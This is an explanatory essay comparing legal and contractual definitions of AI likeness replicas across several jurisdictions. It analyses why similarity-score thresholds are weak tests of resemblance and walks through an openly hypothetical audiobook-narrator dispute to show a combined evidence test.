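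The contract's wording, unlike New York's, makes recognisability a question of fact. A Synthetic that looks like an actual performer no longer counts as a Synthetic. If Briony Monroe were right about Tilly Norwood, and the character appeared in a production under this contract, the producer couldn't treat it as a Synthetic. The producer would need Monroe's consent if an arbitrator accepted the union's broader view of a replica. Otherwise, the character would be neither a replica nor a Synthetic. This problem doesn't arise with an accidental double of someone who isn't a performer, such as Steven Grove.

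The category matters to producers because they may use a Synthetic in place of a human performer only if it brings "significant additional value" to the film. According to the summary, they must show that value even in comparison with a digital replica. They must also notify the union and bargain, and an arbitrator may award more than a human performer would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the parties did not agree on a definition of that phrase, "significant additional value".

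Studios had rejected a simpler idea, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", under which a producer would pay into a union fund what a human actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and Synthetics differ very little in what they can do. The main difference is that a replica is based on a union member, who is entitled to pay and can refuse consent. A producer who wants a famous actress's appeal without her permission might therefore be tempted to use a Synthetic that differs from her just enough that people wouldn't recognise her. The additional-value rule should discourage this, because the union can ask why a replica of some other member wouldn't do.

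The 2026 agreement also closed a loophole about how replicas are made. Producers can now build a replica from footage shot for a film, without scanning the actor in a separate session. According to the summary, the result still counts as a replica and has the same protections. A definition that required a scan would not have covered it.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a looser word than any of these. It defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or altered content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. Taken literally, "resembles" covers almost every realistic face, because an invented face typically looks like thousands of living people. To apply the definition, a regulator will presumably need some standard of recognition, such as whether viewers could connect the face with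 a particular person.

A wide definition does less harm in the EU AI Act because the duties attached to it are mild. People who use AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. The definition gives the person imitated no right to consent or compensation. A company that imitated Johansson's voice and labelled it as AI would have met this duty, but the label would be irrelevant under the NO FAKES Act.

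In July 2025, Denmark's government opened consultation on a draft amendment to its copyright law that is closer to the American bill. The amendment would forbid publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's personal characteristics, such as their appearance or voice, without consent, with exceptions for parody, satire and similar uses. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. The word "imitation" separates deliberate lookalikes from accidental ones better than "resembles" does, because a chance resemblance isn't an imitation. But it may also let a publisher keep using an accidental soundalike after learning whose voice listeners hear in it.

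German courts have applied the general right of personality, which protects people's control over how others use their identity, to imitated voices. In 1989 a Hamburg court ruled against an advertisement that imitated the voice of the dead comedian Heinz Erhardt. In August 2025 a Berlin court applied similar reasoning to AI. It ruled for Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis in German, against a YouTuber who had used an AI voice like his in two videos that also promoted an online shop. The court compared the software to a human voice imitator and awarded €4,000, the cost of a licence.

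The comparison with an imitator suggests that it shouldn't matter whether the software learned from Lehmann's recordings, because an imitator's performance contains no recording of the person imitated. The important fact was that a considerable part of the audience would take the voice for his. The ruling is less helpful to someone whose voice a company matched by chance, because Lehmann's case concerned an imitation.

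China's Civil Code protects a person's voice as it does their likeness, and courts there test whether people can identify the person. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actress surnamed Yin, whose audiobook recordings a company had passed on for use in a text-to-speech product. The court held that her right extended to the AI voice if the general public, or people in the relevant field, could connect it with her by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. She received 250,000 yuan.

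Yin's AI voice was a clone, so the ruling doesn't decide how the law treats a soundalike, though its test of recognition would fit one. The court counted recognition by people in the relevant field, which protects a professional whom colleagues recognise but the public doesn't. It also included intonation and manner of speaking, the features that speaker embeddings capture worst. Greene's complaint about the NotebookLM host's delivery would fit that list better than it fits most American definitions.

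The same approach can defeat a claim. When the basketball player Michael Jordan objected to a Chinese sportswear company's logo, the Supreme People's Court held that the silhouette of a player wasn't his likeness, since an outline without his personal features couldn't identify him. The court wanted the identification to come from the picture of the body itself, even though the public may well have thought of Jordan when it saw the logo, as it thought of Vanna White when it saw Samsung's robot.

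### Five cases under four definitions

Five cases show how the definitions differ in the lookalikes they cover. A replica is a copy of a star. A soundalike is an actor whose natural voice resembles a star's and who licenses a clone of it. A targeted near miss is a photorealistic face designed to evoke a star without being close enough for people to take it for the star. A blend averages several real faces, and a chance double is an invented face that matches someone its maker has never heard of. The entries show whether each definition covers the case, not whether the case is unlawful. Under New York's law, being covered means only that an advertiser must disclose the face.

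| Case | NO FAKES Act: "digital replica" | SAG-AFTRA's 2024 explanation: "digital replica" | New York advertising law: "synthetic performer" | EU AI Act: "deep fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Yes | Yes | No, the star is recognisable | Yes, if it seems authentic |
| Soundalike actor | Probably, if listeners readily identify the voice as the star's | Only if the producer made the character to resemble the star | No, the definition covers only visual performances | Probably, if listeners take it for the star |
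| Targeted near miss | No, if it only reminds people of the star | Yes, the producer created it to resemble the star | Yes, if viewers don't recognise the star | Unclear, since "resembles" may be enough |
| Blend of several people | Yes for each person whom people readily identify | Only if the producer wanted it to resemble one of them | Yes, if nobody is recognisable | Probably only if viewers connect it with someone |
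| Chance double | Yes if readily identifiable, but most private people couldn't sue | No | Yes, if the maker's intention decides | Yes on a literal reading |

The definitions differ most on faces that only remind people of a real person. Under the federal bill, a designer can openly target a star and stay outside the definition by altering the face until people merely think of the star. The union's definition covers that face because it depends on what the producer was trying to do. In New York, an advertiser would even have to treat the same face as an invented person's.

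If viewers recognize only Nora Voss in the blend of her face with another actress's, only Voss has a claim under a recognition test, even though the designer used both women's photographs equally. A test based purely on origin would treat the two women alike, but it would also give a claim to everyone in the generator's training data, including people whose contribution nobody could detect.

### Britain and the evidence of origin

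Britain has no general right to control one's image. A performer who objects to an imitation usually has to rely on passing off, the rule against presenting your goods as somebody else's. The performer must show goodwill (a reputation that attracts customers), a misrepresentation that is likely to deceive the public, and resulting damage. Rihanna won such a case in 2015 over a T-shirt printed with her photograph, because buyers would think she had approved it. In 1959, the actor Alastair Sim failed to get an injunction over a Heinz commercial in which another actor had imitated his voice.

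Passing off depends on what buyers believe, so it could cover a lookalike, but only for someone whose name already helps sell products. Monroe was a little-known actor when she saw her face in Tilly Norwood, and the public was unlikely to think she was endorsing the character. Her better chance was to find out how the studio had made the character.

Equity, the performers' union that took up her complaint, has turned to data protection law for this. Anyone in Britain can ask a company what personal data it holds about them and receive a copy, normally within a month. In autumn 2025 the union announced plans to coordinate these requests so that studios and technology companies would have to answer many performers at once. Performers don't have to prove resemblance to make a request. The requests can also show that a performer's pictures were used to create a character who looks nothing like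 them, which no recognition test would find.

The answers may be less revealing than Equity hopes. A studio that used another company's generator may hold no photographs of the performer, who then has to find the developer and ask again. The developer may hold hundreds of millions of pictures without names attached and be unable to tell which ones show her. So a reply that reports no pictures of her doesn't establish that a resemblance is coincidental.

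Requests to the studio could still turn up evidence that matters more than training data. If a designer kept a photograph of Monroe in a reference folder, or named her in an email about the character's face, that would be personal data about her too, and the studio would have to hand it over unless an exemption applied. Such an email could show that somebody set out to make a lookalike, even if no picture of her ever went into the generator.

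## Similarity scores as a safety limit or a legal test

Legislators could replace a phrase such as "readily identifiable" with a similarity threshold, so that a generated voice would break the law if, for example, it scored above 0.5 against someone's recordings. A publisher could then check a voice before releasing it instead of waiting for complaints, and two judges using the same software would reach the same answer. Technology companies already use automated comparisons to block voices, find videos and clean up collections of faces. Most of these checks have a narrower purpose than deciding whether a face or voice is too similar to a real person's.

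### What companies compare with what

*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a common way to check a voice. The software averages the embeddings of verified recordings of one person, scores a new clip against that average, and treats the clip as synthetic if the two don't match.

OpenAI also checks ChatGPT's speech, because GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice during testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a separate classifier compares the speech with the chosen preset voice as the model talks, and blocks the output if they differ. In the company's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct.

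That 96% depends on how many deviations the test contained. If they made up half of the cases, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones. If only one in 1,000 real conversations contained a deviation, the same classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI acknowledges that it disconnects more non-English conversations than may be necessary.

The check does not protect people whose voices are not on the company's list. Speech in the Sky voice would pass because it matched Sky, no matter how much it reminded people of Scarlett Johansson.

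A list of protected people comes closer to what Johansson wanted. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published less than two months before the dispute over Sky, recommended a "no-go voice list" to block new voices "too similar to prominent figures". Sky might have passed even with Johansson on such a list, since Gupta's test found no evidence that the two voices matched.

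The developer also has to choose whom to protect. In *What are No-Go Voices?*, ElevenLabs says it blocks clones that approximate the voices of prominent public figures. On its help site, the company describes the safeguard as covering political figures, including those involved in US and UK elections. Johansson fits the first description but not the second, and Briony Monroe probably fits neither. ElevenLabs doesn't give the similarity score at which it blocks a voice.

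YouTube's likeness detection can identify only people who sign up for it. They supply an identity document and a short selfie video, and YouTube builds a template of their face from that video and their own uploads. It then scans newly uploaded videos for matching faces, though it may flag genuine footage. Stout (2026) reports in *Made on YouTube 2026* that any adult can now enrol, and that YouTube plans to add speaking voices to make the matches more accurate. Diab (2026) announced on 4 December, in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, that YouTube was starting to roll out a similar tool for singing voices. He doesn't explain how it would distinguish an AI imitation of a singer from an AI voice that happens to sound similar.

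A match on YouTube only opens a review. The enrolled person looks at the video and can ask YouTube to remove it, and YouTube then decides. Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators* reports that the company considers whether the content is realistic, whether it has an AI label and whether it shows a uniquely identifiable person. An invented face that resembles thousands of people might not meet the last condition. Using a score to open a review is sensible because the software only has to find videos worth a person's attention.

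Developers of synthetic face collections sometimes use the similarity score alone to decide which pictures to remove. DCFace's developers did this and missed some leaked identities. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tried removing pictures from HyperFace by rank. For each of two sets of real photographs, they found the 200 closest pairs of real and synthetic pictures and removed the synthetic picture from each pair.

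This method removes at most 200 pictures, whether the collection contains no leaked faces or thousands. HyperFace had 640,000 pictures in this experiment, so the method removed about 0.03% of them. Each invented person appeared in 64 pictures, so removing one can leave 63 others of the same face. Recognition software trained on the cleaned collections worked about as well as before. That answered the researchers' question about performance, but it doesn't assure people whose faces leaked that their pictures were removed.

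### Why a fixed limit fails in both directions

A similarity limit blocks some harmless voices because they match a protected person by chance. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a newly invented voice has a 39% chance of matching at least one person on a list of 500, if the matches are independent. With 10,000 people on the list, the limit would block practically every new voice.

The developer can raise the threshold instead. With 10,000 people on the list, blocking only 5% of harmless voices would require a false match rate of about one in 200,000. But a threshold that strict would let through more voices that resemble someone on the list. As the list grows, the developer therefore has to accept either more false alarms or weaker protection for each person.

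A similarity limit also allows faces that people would recognise. A limit of 0.9 would block the generated face that kept Nora Voss's ordinary features but allow the one that kept her wide-set eyes and thick eyebrows. A fixed limit would also have cleared Ruth Calder's soundalike before the first letter arrived.

*MUTE* (2026) presents a way to alter a recording to make it harder to use in a fake talking-head video. In one test, a clone made from an altered recording counts as a different speaker if its similarity score on ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition model, is 0.25 or less. The paper cautions that these scores don't directly measure how similar two voices sound to people. A clone that scored 0.24 would count as a success for the defence even if the speaker's family recognised the voice.

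A law would also have to name a model and a threshold, and it would need updating whenever engineers replaced the model. Researchers don't agree on a threshold even for ArcFace. In *LAFR*, a study of face restoration, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat 0.6 as the standard, while Merino and colleagues used 0.356.

### When developers train against the score

If a score became a legal limit, developers would train their generators to stay under it. The score would then be worse evidence of resemblance, because a generator can lower it without making a voice less recognisable.

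Suppose a score *S* is the sum of two things, the resemblance *R* that people perceive and an error *E* unrelated to it, all measured from their averages. If *R* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves, the resemblance to expect at a given score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,s$$

If resemblance and error vary equally, half of a score's distance from the average is, on average, error. A voice that scores two points below average is, on average, only one point less like the star than the average voice, and the other point is error in the developer's favour.

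Among pairs of different speakers, Resemblyzer's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.52 with listeners' judgments. If a developer generated 1,000 voices and released the one scored as least similar to a star, its score would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below average. If the relationship between scores and judgments is roughly linear, listeners would find that voice only about 1.7 standard deviations less like the star than average.

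Training a generator to lower its similarity score is riskier than picking a low-scoring voice from a list, because training can push the generator towards errors in the similarity measure that ordinary voices rarely trigger. For example, simple audio filters easily mislead Resemblyzer, so a generator trained to score low on it could learn to boost the high tones and leave the star's voice otherwise unchanged.

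Li and colleagues offer some evidence of this effect from faces. Their software sharpens blurred photographs, and they measure its success partly by the distance between the ArcFace embeddings of the restored face and the original. They trained two versions that differed only in the model used to preserve the face's identity, which was a general-purpose image model in one and ArcFace itself in the other.

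| Measure (lower is better, except for pixel accuracy) | Trained with the general image model | Trained with ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace distance from the original | 42.45 | 38.42 |
| Error in the position of facial features | 2.750 | 2.895 |
| Difference in structure and texture (DISTS) | 0.1795 | 0.1858 |
| Unnaturalness of the picture (NIQE) | 4.716 | 5.184 |
| Pixel accuracy (PSNR, higher is better) | 26.26 | 25.92 |

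Training on ArcFace improved the ArcFace result by about 9% and made every other measure in the table worse. Li and colleagues call this "metric leakage". They explain that ArcFace learns to ignore lighting, pose and texture, which restoration software has to get right, so they use ArcFace only to evaluate the finished faces.

The error in feature positions is the most relevant of the other measures, since a face with its eyes slightly out of place may look less like the real person. But that error rose by only about 5%, and Li and colleagues didn't test likeness with human viewers, so some of the ArcFace gain could be a real improvement in likeness. Their training also pushed faces towards a match, whereas a safety limit would push them away from one. The experiment supports the general argument but doesn't show how badly a limit would fail.

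Keeping the test model out of training helps, but a developer who scores hundreds of finished voices and releases only those that pass is still selecting for the model's errors. An outside tester could limit this by using models the developer can't query and restricting the number of attempts.

### Four kinds of evidence

A better test would combine rankings, several models, people's judgments and the maker's records.

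Ranking shows whether a resemblance is unusual. The tester compares the generated voice with the complainant's voice and those of several hundred comparable people, as the Arizona State team did with Sky, and counts how many are at least as close as the complainant's. This method needs no universal threshold, but the result depends on who is in the group, since a resemblance looks rarer in a more varied one. Both sides should therefore agree on the group before anyone sees a score.

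Using several models reduces the risk that one model's quirks decide the result. But models are often trained on similar recordings and miss similar features, such as rhythm, so agreement among five models doesn't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

Blind panels measure perceived identity directly, provided that their members know the complainant and see or hear the generated version among similar ones. Such panels are hard to assemble for private people, whose friends have probably heard about the complaint. Many people could serve on a panel for a celebrity, but they may already have learned from publicity which resemblance to notice.

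Casting notes, prompts, reference pictures and lists of training data help explain why the resemblance exists, but the company usually controls these records and may have kept few of them. Its public summary can't replace them. For example, OpenAI's statement in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that Voice Mode was created solely from real voices doesn't explain why the company chose those voices. Records also can't show whether anyone notices a resemblance.

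Running the whole test on every generated face would cost far too much. A developer could score everything but run the full test only when a product will reach a large audience, the score shows a close match, or several people independently name the same person. The last condition is needed because Calder's soundalike would not have scored high enough to trigger a review.

### Ruth Calder's narrator, step by step

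Suppose Calder and the audiobook publisher agree to this test. They choose 400 other women of similar age and accent who present radio programmes or narrate books. They take read-aloud clips of equal length and match the balance of high and low tones. Then they use three models to score how similar the synthetic narrator is to Calder and to each of the other 400. The numbers below are invented, except for the 0.25 cutoff, which *MUTE* uses.

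| Model | Narrator's score against Calder | Score that counts as a match | Other women at least as close, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's own model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 8 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.21 | 0.25 | 21 |
| Resemblyzer | 0.74 | 0.80 | 4 |

A fixed limit would end the dispute here, because all three scores are below their thresholds. The rankings are more informative. Depending on the model, Calder is closer to the narrator than about 95 to 99% of the other women are. The three shares of women at least as close as Calder can't be multiplied to get odds of about one in 95,000, because the models aren't independent. The middle share, 8 in 400, is a fairer summary. By that measure Calder does resemble the narrator, but so would about 100 women in a profession of 5,000.

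Next, the two sides recruit 60 regular listeners to Calder's old programme who haven't heard about the dispute. Each hears the narrator and ten other synthetic female voices in random order, and writes down who, if anyone, each voice reminds them of. They hear a real recording of Calder last, so that it can't influence their earlier answers. Forty-eight recognise it, and the analysis uses only their answers, since the others may not know her voice well enough.

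Of those 48 listeners, 21 (44%) had named Calder for the narrator, compared with 24 of 480 answers (5%) for the other ten voices. With so few listeners, the true figure for the narrator could plausibly be from 30% to 58%, but even 30% is far above 5%. The letters to the publisher therefore reflected a resemblance that many listeners heard.

The listeners also say whether they think the voice is actually Calder's, and 9 of the 48 (19%) say it is. The choice of question matters legally because the jury in the Tom Waits case had to apply the stricter of the two. The panel can supply both percentages, but a court would still have to decide which one counts and how high it must be.

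The panel can't show that Calder has a better claim than the eight women whose voices were at least as close in the publisher's model. Their own listeners might name them just as often. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the experiment with each woman's audience.

Finally, the publisher hands over its records. A producer typed a description of a low, dry, unhurried woman's voice, listened to 30 results and picked the seventeenth. The notes on the other 29 are about pace and clarity. Nobody mentions Calder or radio, and the audit of the training data found no recording of her. This is good evidence that the resemblance was accidental, although a producer who wanted a voice like Calder's might have avoided writing that down.

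The test therefore supports the finding that many people who know Calder hear her in the narrator, but the publisher probably didn't intend the resemblance. The publisher has no reason to apologise for making the voice. Now that it has the panel's results, though, it can't reasonably deny the resemblance, and it should replace the narrator or at least tell listeners that the voice isn't Calder's.

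That finding could change if the producer had rejected the first 16 voices in an email that said "closer to Ruth Calder, please". The scores and the panel's answers would be the same, but the publisher would have made a deliberate imitation. If the panel had named Calder no more often for the narrator than for the other voices, the email would show only that the publisher had tried and failed to make a lookalike.
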